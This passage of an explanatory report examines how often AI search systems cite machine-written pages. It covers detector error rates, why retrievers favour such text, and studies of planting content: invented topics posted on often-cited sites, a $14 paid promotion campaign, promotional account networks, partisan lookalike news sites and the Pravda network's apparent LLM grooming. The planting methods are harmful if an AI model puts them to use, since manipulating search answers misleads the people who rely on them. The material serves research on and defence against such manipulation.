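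The figures from Ahrefs, which sells marketing software with a built-in detector, differ most from the rest. In *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, Ong (2025) took the top three links from a million AI Overviews and ran the 500,000 pages in the company's database through its detector. Only 3.6% came out as "pure AI", 8.6% as "pure human" and 87.8% as a mixture. The title is therefore true only if mixed pages count as AI-generated. Depending on how much AI text a page needs in order to count, the same data give almost any answer:

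- 3.6% of cited pages are entirely AI text.
- 11.5% are more than 70% AI text.
- 36.2% are more than 40% AI text.
- 91.4% contain at least some.

The mixed group is suspiciously large. In an earlier Ahrefs study, the detector also classed 71.7% of new web pages as mixed. In Graphite's sample of articles, Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%, and GPTZero, another detector, classed 6.4% as mixed. The samples differ, but not enough to explain the gap. The Ahrefs detector may be picking up traces of AI editing that the others miss, or it may be mistaking occasional human-written sentences for AI text. Ong gives no error rates, so there is no way to tell which, and the Ahrefs figures deserve less weight than the others.

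### How detectors work and fail

Pangram's detector is a language model trained on many examples of human and machine text to tell them apart. Binoculars needs no such training and uses two existing language models to measure how predictable a text is. Part of its score is perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words in the text a low probability. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate likely words. But an unusual subject raises perplexity no matter who is writing, so Binoculars divides perplexity by a second number, which reflects how poorly one model predicts the other's choices of next word on the same text. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

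Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging a text. A stricter cut-off flags fewer human texts by mistake (false positives) but misses more machine-written ones. On RAID, a large test set of human and machine texts, reducing Binoculars' false positives from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts it missed from 20% to 27%, as He and Govindan note. False positives can be the bigger problem when measuring how much of the web is machine-written. If 5% of sites were machine-written, and a detector caught all of them but also flagged 1% of human sites, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be human-written.

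Web pages are harder to classify than the clean passages used in most tests. Detectors need a reasonable amount of text. In one test, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written passages of 256 tokens (word fragments) but 20% of those half as long. When Dolezal and colleagues put the same machine-written texts inside a web page's code, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 100% to 88.6%. Binoculars was also worse at detecting text by Anthropic's Claude than text by GPT-4o or Gemini. Pangram did well in all of these tests.

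Some human text looks machine-written for reasons unrelated to style. A method by He and Govindan flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can predict every verse. Page templates can also make human text look machine-written. Visokay and colleagues set the cut-off of a detector, Open Pangram, so that it would flag 1% of human texts in a test set. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any machine-written text was online, and it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. It caught only 36% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. They corrected their estimates for these errors.

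Commercial detectors seem to be much better. Pangram 4 flagged just two of 20,100 pages from the same period. Graphite measured a false-positive rate of 1.8% for Pangram on articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022, but it took the articles from a 2026 copy of the web. Some site owners may have used a model to rewrite their articles since then, in which case a few of the apparent false positives were correct.

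Detectors also differ in what they count as machine-written. On essays that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Both results are defensible, because the essays were only partly machine-written. But a study that uses Open Pangram will report a higher share of machine-written pages than one that uses Binoculars, even if both examine the same pages.

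### Correcting the 16%

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram twice before relying on it. The first test used 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they had generated with GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Pangram classified all 400 correctly. The second used 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-generated content, and Pangram missed 33 (31.4%). The second test resembles the audit more closely because the articles came from real websites, whose owners may have edited or disguised the text.

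A detector's error rates make it possible to estimate the true share from the observed one. Sensitivity is the proportion of machine-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the proportion of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

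true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed share in the audit was 16%, and the sensitivity from the second test was 68.6%. If Pangram never flagged human pages, its specificity would be 100% and the true share would be 0.16 / 0.686, or about 23%. If it flagged 4% of human pages, the true share would be (0.16 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.686 + 0.96 − 1), or about 19%. Graphite's false-positive rate of 1.8% gives 21%. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe their 16% as a lower bound, which holds as long as false positives are rare enough.

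The 68.6% is the weakest number in this calculation, partly because the test and the audit treated uncertain results differently. In the test, the researchers counted 14 of 17 "Mixed" articles as machine-written, but in the audit they left out the "Possibly AI" pages. Under the audit's rule, Pangram's sensitivity on the 105 articles would have been between 55% and 71%, and if there were no false positives, the true share would be between 22% and 29%.

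The test also assumes that a model wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't confirm. They ran GPTZero on the same articles, and their counts imply that both detectors classed the same 23 as human. If a model had written all the articles and the detectors made errors independently, one would expect both to misclassify only about ten. The detectors may tend to miss the same machine-written articles, but people may also have written some of the 23, since a content farm can copy human articles as well as generate its own. If people wrote all 23, Pangram correctly flagged 72 of 82 machine-written articles, a sensitivity of 88%. The corrected share would then be 18% if Pangram had no false positives and 14% if it flagged 4% of human pages.

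Correcting for detector errors can also lower an estimate. Graphite's study found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were machine-written. In Graphite's own tests, the detector it used wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed only 0.6% of machine-written ones. Correcting for those rates lowers the 18% to about 14%. The plausible range is therefore about 14% to 29%, and about 20% is a reasonable guess for these systems and subjects.

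These corrections work for large collections of pages, where errors in both directions partly cancel out, but they can't settle whether a particular page is machine-written. When Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial version on 62,370 pages, the two agreed in 96% of cases. Most of that agreement was on human-written pages, which are more common and easier to classify. After discounting agreement by chance, they scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Flagging a single work can also have serious consequences. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its newly chosen winner under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, report no conclusive finding.

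A reader could still run a cited page through a detector. Suppose 20% of cited pages are machine-written, and the detector flags 68.6% of those and 4% of human-written pages. About one in five flagged pages would then be human-written. For a page that wasn't flagged, the chance of being machine-written would fall from 20% to about 8%.

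## Why do search systems select machine-written pages?

In an AI search system, a search engine finds and ranks pages that might answer the query, and the model that writes the answer then chooses which to cite. In laboratory tests, some common ranking methods rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias. The bias seems to come mainly from the examples that developers use to train these methods, so it isn't inevitable. It is less clear how much it affects the citations people see, because real search engines rank pages on more than their text.

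### How a search engine ranks pages

The simplest search method still in wide use is keyword ranking, usually with a formula called BM25. It scores a page on the query words the page contains, giving more points for rarer words and adjusting for the page's length. It matches words, not meanings, so a page that says only "physicians" gets no points for the query word "doctors".

A neural retriever uses a language model to turn the query and each page into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It scores a page by how well the two vectors match, usually with a dot product:

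score(q, d) = h(q) · h(d)

Here h(q) is the query's vector and h(d) is the document's. A search engine can compute the document vectors in advance, which makes this fast enough for large collections.

Many systems then reorder the best results with a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and the pages together. A general-purpose language model can also do this. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), for example, each model received a query and eight documents in one prompt and returned a complete ranking.

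### The first evidence of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 human-written research abstracts from SciFact and about 110,000 human-written Wikipedia passages from NQ320K. They mixed the rewrites with the originals, so every query had at least two correct results with the same meaning, one by a person and one by a model. People who compared samples of the pairs mostly found the two versions equally relevant.

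ANCE, a neural retriever, ranked a correct machine-written abstract first for 24.7% of the SciFact queries and a correct human-written one first for 15.3%. BM25 ranked the human-written one first more often (26.7% against 21.0%). The re-rankers favored machine-written abstracts most strongly. One of them, monoT5, reordered BM25's top 100 results and put a machine-written abstract first for 39.7% of queries and a human-written one first for 19.7%. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, the neural models still favored the machine-written versions, but BM25 ranked each version first about equally often.

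### Do retrievers prefer predictable text?

The early explanation was that search systems favor text with low perplexity, a measure of unpredictability that some AI-text detectors also use. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, and neural retrievers are built from language models, which learn by predicting words. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this by having Llama 2 rewrite texts with more or less random word choice. The less random versions were more predictable, and ANCE, a neural retriever, scored them higher in all three collections tested.

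They also used a regression to separate the effect of predictability from that of meaning. More predictable text scored significantly higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection. But the regression used only the differences in predictability that came from whether a person or a model had written the text. This works only if authorship affects the score solely through predictability. If retrievers also gave higher scores to text organised the way models organise a paragraph, for example, the regression would attribute that effect to predictability too.

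*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested this explanation more directly, by measuring predictability with the retrievers' own encoders, and found evidence against it. If retrievers preferred predictable text, they should usually have scored the more predictable version in each pair higher. They did so only about half the time, and one retriever, Contriever, did so in 42.2% of pairs on SciFact.

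### How training creates the preference

Developers usually train neural retrievers on queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. The most common collection is MS MARCO. Training raises the scores of the marked passages and lowers those of other passages, known as negatives.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five retrievers that depended most on training with relevance labels favoured machine-written text in every collection, although some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The other eight varied a lot. Among general-purpose models, GTE favoured machine-written text in 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text in 12. SimCSE, which was trained without relevance labels, favoured human text in 13.

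The researchers then trained SimCSE and two other retrievers of its kind on MS MARCO. The three favoured machine-written text in 16 of 42 combinations before training and in 38 afterwards. In a few cases where a retriever had strongly favoured machine-written text, training weakened the preference. Training on MS MARCO seems to give different retrievers a similar, fairly mild bias towards machine-written text.

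Xion and Nejdl's comparison of two public versions of Contriever is consistent with this. The version without relevance training put a correct human abstract first for 27.7% of SciFact queries and a machine-written one first for 22.7%. The version trained on MS MARCO put the human abstract first for 24.0% and the machine-written one first for 31.0%. Their other MS MARCO results are harder to interpret because the three models that Xion and Nejdl trained became worse at finding the right text overall.

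Changing a retriever's training data can reverse the bias. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the human passages in NQ320K, it ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine-written version first for 14.6%. When they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, it ranked the rewrite first for 36.7% of queries and the human version first for 22.1%. A company that trains a retriever on recent web text that includes machine-written pages could strengthen the bias without meaning to.

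MS MARCO itself dates from 2016, so its passages can't have taught retrievers what ChatGPT's writing looks like. But the passages marked as relevant differ from the rest in some of the ways that machine-written text differs from human text. They are more predictable and use slightly rarer words. Under this kind of training, a retriever's score approximates a ratio:

score(q, d) ≈ log [P(q, d among relevant pairs) / P(q, d among non-relevant pairs)]

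Any feature that is more common among relevant passages than among negatives raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query. If a smooth, explanatory style were twice as common among relevant passages as among negatives, whatever the query, every page in that style would gain about log 2. Predictability is probably just one sign of such a style, and a weak one. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-document pairs.

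*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) gives a better idea of which documents retrievers have learned to favour. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's vector, without any query, whether people had marked the document as relevant. It beat chance on unseen documents in most collections. The documents marked as relevant tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while those nobody had judged were more often niche, fragmentary or highly technical. When the researchers matched Wikipedia paragraphs on features such as length, neural retrievers still found the favoured kind much more easily. The gap was considerably smaller for BM25.

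They didn't test machine-written text, but content farms typically ask models for tidy overviews of popular subjects. The invented clinic's article on nelvaprin would fit the pattern better than the trial report with the original measurements, and so would a good article by a pharmacist. On this account, machine-written pages benefit because many of them resemble the answers that people once marked as relevant, not because retrievers favor machine authorship itself.

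### Reducing the bias

If training data causes the bias, changing the data should reduce it. Huang and colleagues measured bias on a scale from −1, where all the top five results are machine-written, to +1, where all are human-written. Retrievers trained with negatives chosen for their similarity to the query averaged −0.109. When every negative was a passage that people had marked as relevant to some other query, the average was −0.023, because style no longer separated the relevant passages from the negatives. However, these retrievers were worse at finding relevant pages.

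Their other method needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the vectors of machine-written texts and their human counterparts, scaled the result to length one (n), and removed that component from each page's vector (v):

v′ = v − (v · n)n

On five collections, this cut ANCE's average bias to 10% of its original size, but left four other retrievers with 48% to 67% of theirs. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed estimating how much predictability adds to a page's score and subtracting it. That also reduced the bias in their tests, but it seems unlikely to be a full solution if predictability is only a small part of the cause.

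Keyword ranking can favour machine-written pages even though it involves no training that might need correcting. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that BM25 and three similar methods favoured human documents when people wrote the queries and machine-written documents when a model had rephrased them. These methods rank pages higher when they use the same words as the query, and different models tend to choose the same words. This matters for AI search because systems such as ChatGPT rewrite the user's question into new queries.

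### Which of the retrieved pages the model cites

Pages near the top of the results get far more citations, though position itself seems to explain little of the difference. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave everyday questions to a search agent based on GPT-5.4. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. The researchers then replayed the same searches with pairs of pages swapped and everything else unchanged. Moving a page up raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points in the main test and not at all in a second one. Higher-ranked pages are probably cited more because they match the question better. Ranking still matters a great deal, because the model can cite only the pages it receives.

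Layout also has some effect. Selvam and Ghosh had a model rewrite one page in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists or a table. The structured version received about 0.5 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). It was unclear whether the structure also made the page more likely to be cited at all. Chatbots often use headings and lists, so machine-written pages may receive slightly more citations, but people can format pages the same way.

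There is less evidence on whether the answering model treats human-written and machine-written pages differently. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), GPT and Llama models acting as judges preferred their own passages to human ones, even when their own passages contained false answers. The preference was weaker when the models used the passages to answer questions. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can instead favour sources labelled as human-written, but few web pages carry such labels.

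### An experiment that adds machine-written pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, followed machine-written pages through both selections. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 more pages per query, each a new article combining a random subset of the original pages. They prompted it to act as a search engine optimisation specialist and to include distinctive keywords from the originals.

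The researchers added these pages one at a time, ranked the growing pool with either BM25 or GPT-5-nano, and had GPT-5-nano write an answer with citations. They tracked three shares:

- Pool contamination is the machine-written share of all the pages available for a query.
- Exposure contamination is the machine-written share of the top ten results.
- Citation contamination is the machine-written share of the pages cited in the answer.

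A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers against MS MARCO's reference answers.

| Ranker | Pages added per query | Pool | Top ten | Citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5 | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
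| GPT-5-nano | 10 | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20 | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

With BM25, the machine-written share grew at each step, from 67% of the pool to 81% of the top ten results and 87% of the citations. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most citations now led to pages written by the same model that wrote the answers.

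Part of the shift was reasonable, because the machine-written pages contained the correct answer more often than the originals did (67% against 52%). At the end, a ranker picking at random from only the correct pages would have chosen machine-written ones about 72% of the time. The keywords probably explain much of the remaining rise to 81%, since BM25, which has no learned preference for machine-written text, finished with about the same share as the language-model ranker. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone fills a pool with pages built to rank well, but provides little evidence about source bias itself.

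Yu and colleagues also tested a pool of misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled 19% of BM25's top-ten places but received only 0.5% of the citations. The language-model ranker put almost none of them in the top ten. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, but chance could explain much of this small drop.

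These results don't show that models can reliably spot false pages. BM25 can't judge truth, yet misleading pages also made up a far smaller share of its top results than of the pool, so they must have matched the queries poorly. The answering model may have ignored many of them for the same reason. A false page that closely matches the question would be a harder test, and anyone planting pages would try to write one.

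The rest of the set-up was also simpler than real search. GPT-5-nano wrote the pages, answered the questions and did half of the ranking, and a stronger model might choose differently. The 30 pages for each query had no incoming links, history or reputation that a ranker could use. The model wrote the helpful pages from Google's top results, so they kept much of the originals' accuracy, while content farms don't always start from such good material.

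### AI search and ordinary search choose different pages

On the real web, search systems seem to filter out more machine-written pages than they favour. An estimated 20% or so of cited pages are machine-written, compared with 33% of English-only pages on the web, though the estimates use different detectors and definitions, so the gap is only a rough guide. A likely reason for the gap is that search engines consider a site's links and reputation as well as its text.

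AI search seems to give reputation less weight than ordinary search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025, and recorded any Google AI Overviews that appeared. All three returned sources for 7,439 queries. Among those queries, the top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites 52.7% of the time in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely to use government and educational sites, where machine-written text is rarer.

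On average, only 18% of the pages that either Google's ordinary results or its AI Overview returned for a query appeared in both. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) also reports low overlap between Google's top ten and the sites that several AI systems cite. But low overlap alone doesn't mean that AI search chooses worse pages. Grossman and colleagues found even less overlap between the ordinary results of Google and Bing on a sample of 100 queries.

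AI search systems also differ in which sites they cite. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Search GPT cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries and Google's AI Overviews for 28%, although Wikipedia appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81%. Search GPT also favoured edited sources such as Britannica and Reuters. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, had the highest machine-written share in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos. Its 25 most-cited sites received only 16% of its citations, compared with 28–32% for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. A system that spreads its citations across many little-known sites will probably cite more content farms.

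Publishers also contribute by blocking AI systems from using their pages. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that appeared regularly in Google's ordinary results, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and the *New York Times*. All of them block Google-Extended, the control that lets a site keep its content out of Gemini's training and cited answers. Sites that block it also appeared less often in AI Overviews, even though the block doesn't apply there. Publishers have understandable reasons for blocking Google-Extended, but each block leaves Gemini with fewer edited, mostly human-written pages to choose from. Content farms that want visitors have a strong incentive to allow access.

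## How easily can someone plant a page that AI systems will cite?

Getting AI search systems to cite a new page is cheap and often quick if few other pages cover the same topic. It is much harder on topics that many people have already written about, and a system that cites a page may not repeat its claims. Companies sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI search systems will cite or repeat it. Source bias may give machine-written pages a slight advantage, but the choice of website and the number of competing pages seem to matter more.

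### An invented concept on ten AI search systems

The most thorough test so far comes from Fudan University in China. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, first asked ten AI search systems the same 120 questions. Four serve mainly English speakers (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six mainly Chinese speakers (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). Their answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites, and more than a third of the citations came from Grok.

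Each system's 20 most-cited sites received a large share of its citations, from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. On average, about eight of a system's ten most-cited sites let ordinary people post, although the pages it cited may not have been written by ordinary users. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites, and 15 had only low or moderate barriers to both.

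In April 2026, the researchers planted articles on three topics: an invented concept, an opinion in a real debate about technology, and an invented product. Each article contained markers, such as made-up phrases or numbers, that would show up in an answer if a system had used the text. They posted 27 articles across nine sites that the AI systems often cited, then asked every system five questions a day about each topic for a week.

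Eight of the ten systems cited the articles on the invented concept within the seven days. Across all three topics, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. The results varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Answers with a citation, after the first one | Answers with a marker, after the first citation | Estimated share of all answers with a citation |
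|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% | 9% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% | 5% |

The two middle columns are the paper's own rates. They start from the day a system first cited an article on the topic and leave out systems that never did, so they apply only once planting has worked. The last column covers all 1,004 answers and assumes that each topic accounted for a third of them.

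Systems often cited an article without repeating anything distinctive from it. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers, but none of those answers contained a marker. ByteDance's Doubao cited them in 30 of 35 answers and used a marker in 23. An answer without a marker may still have drawn on the article, since the markers cover only a few details.

All of these articles count as machine-written because ChatGPT drafted them, although the researchers then edited them by hand. The experiment included no human-written articles for comparison, so it can't show whether a person's text would have done better or worse.

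The team then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment, and put one post about each on three sites. Systems cited a post in 32.4% of 2,100 answers. The most successful topic was cited by eight systems and the typical one by five, but one topic was never cited.

### Where planting failed

DeepSeek didn't cite any of the 27 articles during the first week. Qwen never cited the articles on the invented concept, although it cited those on the other two topics within a day. A method of influencing one AI system may therefore not work on another.

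The choice of website made a large difference. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of similar articles about little-known places, then put one article from each pair on a site that AI systems often cited and the other on a site they had rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer. The team then kept adding posts to the less-cited sites. The most successful of these needed 20 posts before any AI system cited one, and a self-hosted WordPress site still had no citations after 40 posts and a week's wait.

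Posting more articles on an often-cited site brought diminishing returns. One article about an invented topic on a popular Chinese site drew 24 citations in total from the ten systems, while 20 articles drew 128, about five times as many. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles. The tests with different numbers of articles used different invented topics, so differences between topics may explain some of the increase.

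AI systems can continue to cite a planted page after it has been deleted. The researchers removed all 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao and several other systems kept citing some of them over the next four days. A reader who followed one of those links would have found nothing and might reasonably have concluded that the model had made up the source.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably manipulate any answer or recommendation they choose. Most of the topics they tested had little or no competition, and they avoided health, finance and politics. They measured citations and markers, not whether readers believed the answers. They expect their exact percentages to change as the systems do.

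### A $14 purchase

People who don't want to do this themselves can pay a GEO vendor. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 companies that sell such services or closely related ones, whose advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They then paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT.

Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using established accounts that had posted about unrelated products. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of its invented details. None of the ten systems had mentioned those details before the purchase.

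This was one purchase, on a topic with no other material available, and the confirmed citation came from one AI system. It shows that such a service can work very quickly, but not how often it works. The vendor rewrote the researchers' material before posting it, and it is unclear whether the vendor used a language model.

### A network of promotional accounts

Real customers want to promote products that have competitors, which is harder. The best evidence on whether GEO vendors can do this is in *GEOHUNTER*, in which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a large commercial operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then looked up the other clients those accounts promoted, searched for more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network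 if it showed signs of coordination, such as sharing titles with other accounts.

This led them to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They studied 1,985 of these in detail and estimate that the accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles. Apart from the two they ordered, the researchers had to infer which articles were promotions, and they couldn't confirm who had paid for them. Their methods seem fairly accurate. In a sample checked by an annotator, about 92% of the accounts the researchers had assigned to the network belonged to it. The annotator also agreed with 89% of a sample of article labels.

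The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, they have a median of nine followers. Among articles for lesser-known clients, 36% advertised consumer goods, 17% health products and 14% financial services. Bad advice about health products or financial services could harm readers.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, for recommendations in product categories that the network had targeted. All nine cited the network's articles. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% were by network accounts they had identified. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that matched the network's articles or named the client, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. Both figures come from nine questions chosen because the network had written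 about their topics, so its share of citations in general must be far smaller.

It is less certain how much the network changed the assistants' recommendations. In answers to a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. The paper's abstract presents its results as showing that such placements work, but according to its methods section, these rates show only an association. Some clients may be popular enough that an assistant would name them anyway, and there are no answers from before the campaigns for comparison.

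One example is more persuasive because its wording is unusual. When asked three times to rank road bike brands, Wenxin twice described "one king and four queens", with one of the network's clients as the king. On Bilibili alone, 107 accounts had used that phrase in the titles of 254 articles. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the ranking in their titles. A good reputation might explain why Wenxin recommended the bike, but it wouldn't explain why Wenxin used that phrase.

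It is unclear whether a language model wrote the network's articles. They go back to January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, so people probably wrote at least some of the older ones. Human authorship wouldn't much help a reader who checks the citations, because five articles by five accounts could all have come from the same vendor.

### Data voids

Planting works best in a data void, a topic on which few pages exist. ChatGPT's quick setting retrieves only about 23 candidate pages per answer, so a new page on a topic with a thousand others has to outrank nearly all of them. If only ten other pages exist, the search tool will probably return the new page as soon as it has indexed it, and the model will have little to compare it with. The invented concept in the Fudan experiment was the extreme case, because the researchers had written every page about it.

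Real topics can be data voids too, such as a drug in its first months on the market, an event from this morning or a candidate for a city council. A narrow question can be a void even when its broad subject isn't. Thousands of pages discuss the cost of living in the United States, but very few compare what two candidates in one congressional district have said about it. A content farm can also fill a void without targeting it, because a farm that publishes an article on every drug it can find will sometimes be the first to cover one.

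Voids also affect how accurate the answers are. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources on a topic are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better on such questions once fact-checking articles enter their training data. The simplest remedy for a void may therefore be to publish reliable material on the topic, though someone first has to notice the void.

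### Local news sites that promote candidates

Elections raise many narrow questions that few pages answer, and political groups have been publishing pages to fill that gap. Some run websites that look like independent local newspapers but exist to promote one side. In autumn 2026, before the US midterms, two tests checked whether chatbots cite these sites.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using election questions that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Nearly half (48.2%) cited at least one partisan lookalike, but only one answer labeled a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

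The share of answers citing a lookalike ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If the 168 answers were divided equally, each chatbot gave only 24, so the smaller differences between the others don't mean much. The questions centred on particular sites, so the rate for election questions in general is probably lower. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, though NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of the sources chatbots cite.

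The second test covered a single network. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that the broadcaster NPR put 37 questions about candidates to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, and that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. When NPR asked which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* described itself as a source of reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its articles were about McCann.

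The *Beacon* belonged to a group of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats. NPR couldn't find out who ran them. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied any involvement, and McCann didn't respond. The sites had all been online only since 15 September, about five weeks before NPR's test. The WordPress site in the Fudan experiment, by contrast, had no citations after 40 posts. A week may have been too short for that site, or the lookalikes may have faced less competition or suited AI search better. In any case, a new website can evidently earn citations without relying on an established platform's reputation.

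Gemini didn't cite the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites didn't appear on the first page of Google Search or in its AI Overviews. That may partly be because Google had already acted against them. At least one of the sites had appeared on the first page in early October, and Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted swiftly. OpenAI told NPR that it takes action when people bring problems to its attention. After that reply, NPR asked ChatGPT one of the questions five more times, and it cited the *Beacon* every time. NPR had asked each of the original questions only once, so the 19 could easily have been a few higher or lower.

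People can build lookalike local news sites without a language model. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described a network of at least 51 of them in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The sites mixed slanted political stories with local news from other outlets and short pieces about sports teams. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reported that NewsGuard had counted 1,265 partisan lookalikes by June 2024, slightly more than the number of daily local newspapers in the US.

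It isn't clear whether a model wrote the sites in NewsGuard's audit. There is some evidence of AI use in the network of 37 sites that NPR examined. VisionHeight, the security firm that identified the sites, thinks the operator may have used AI because so many articles appeared in batches. That suspicion is reasonable, but a few people with a template could also publish in batches.

These pages weren't necessarily false. Most of the sites in NPR's test were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. A reader who followed ChatGPT's link to the *Beacon* might well have found accurate statements about McCann's policies. But they couldn't have told from the page who had chosen those statements or what the site had left out about his opponents.

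### The Pravda network

People disagree most about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but have few readers, so some researchers suspect the sites are aimed mainly at AI systems, a tactic sometimes called LLM grooming.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that about a third of 450 answers from ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network. That August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged the idea that this grooming had succeeded, in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Most of the answers that referred to those sites warned that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers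 concluded that the chatbots cited such sites mainly because reliable pages on those topics were scarce.

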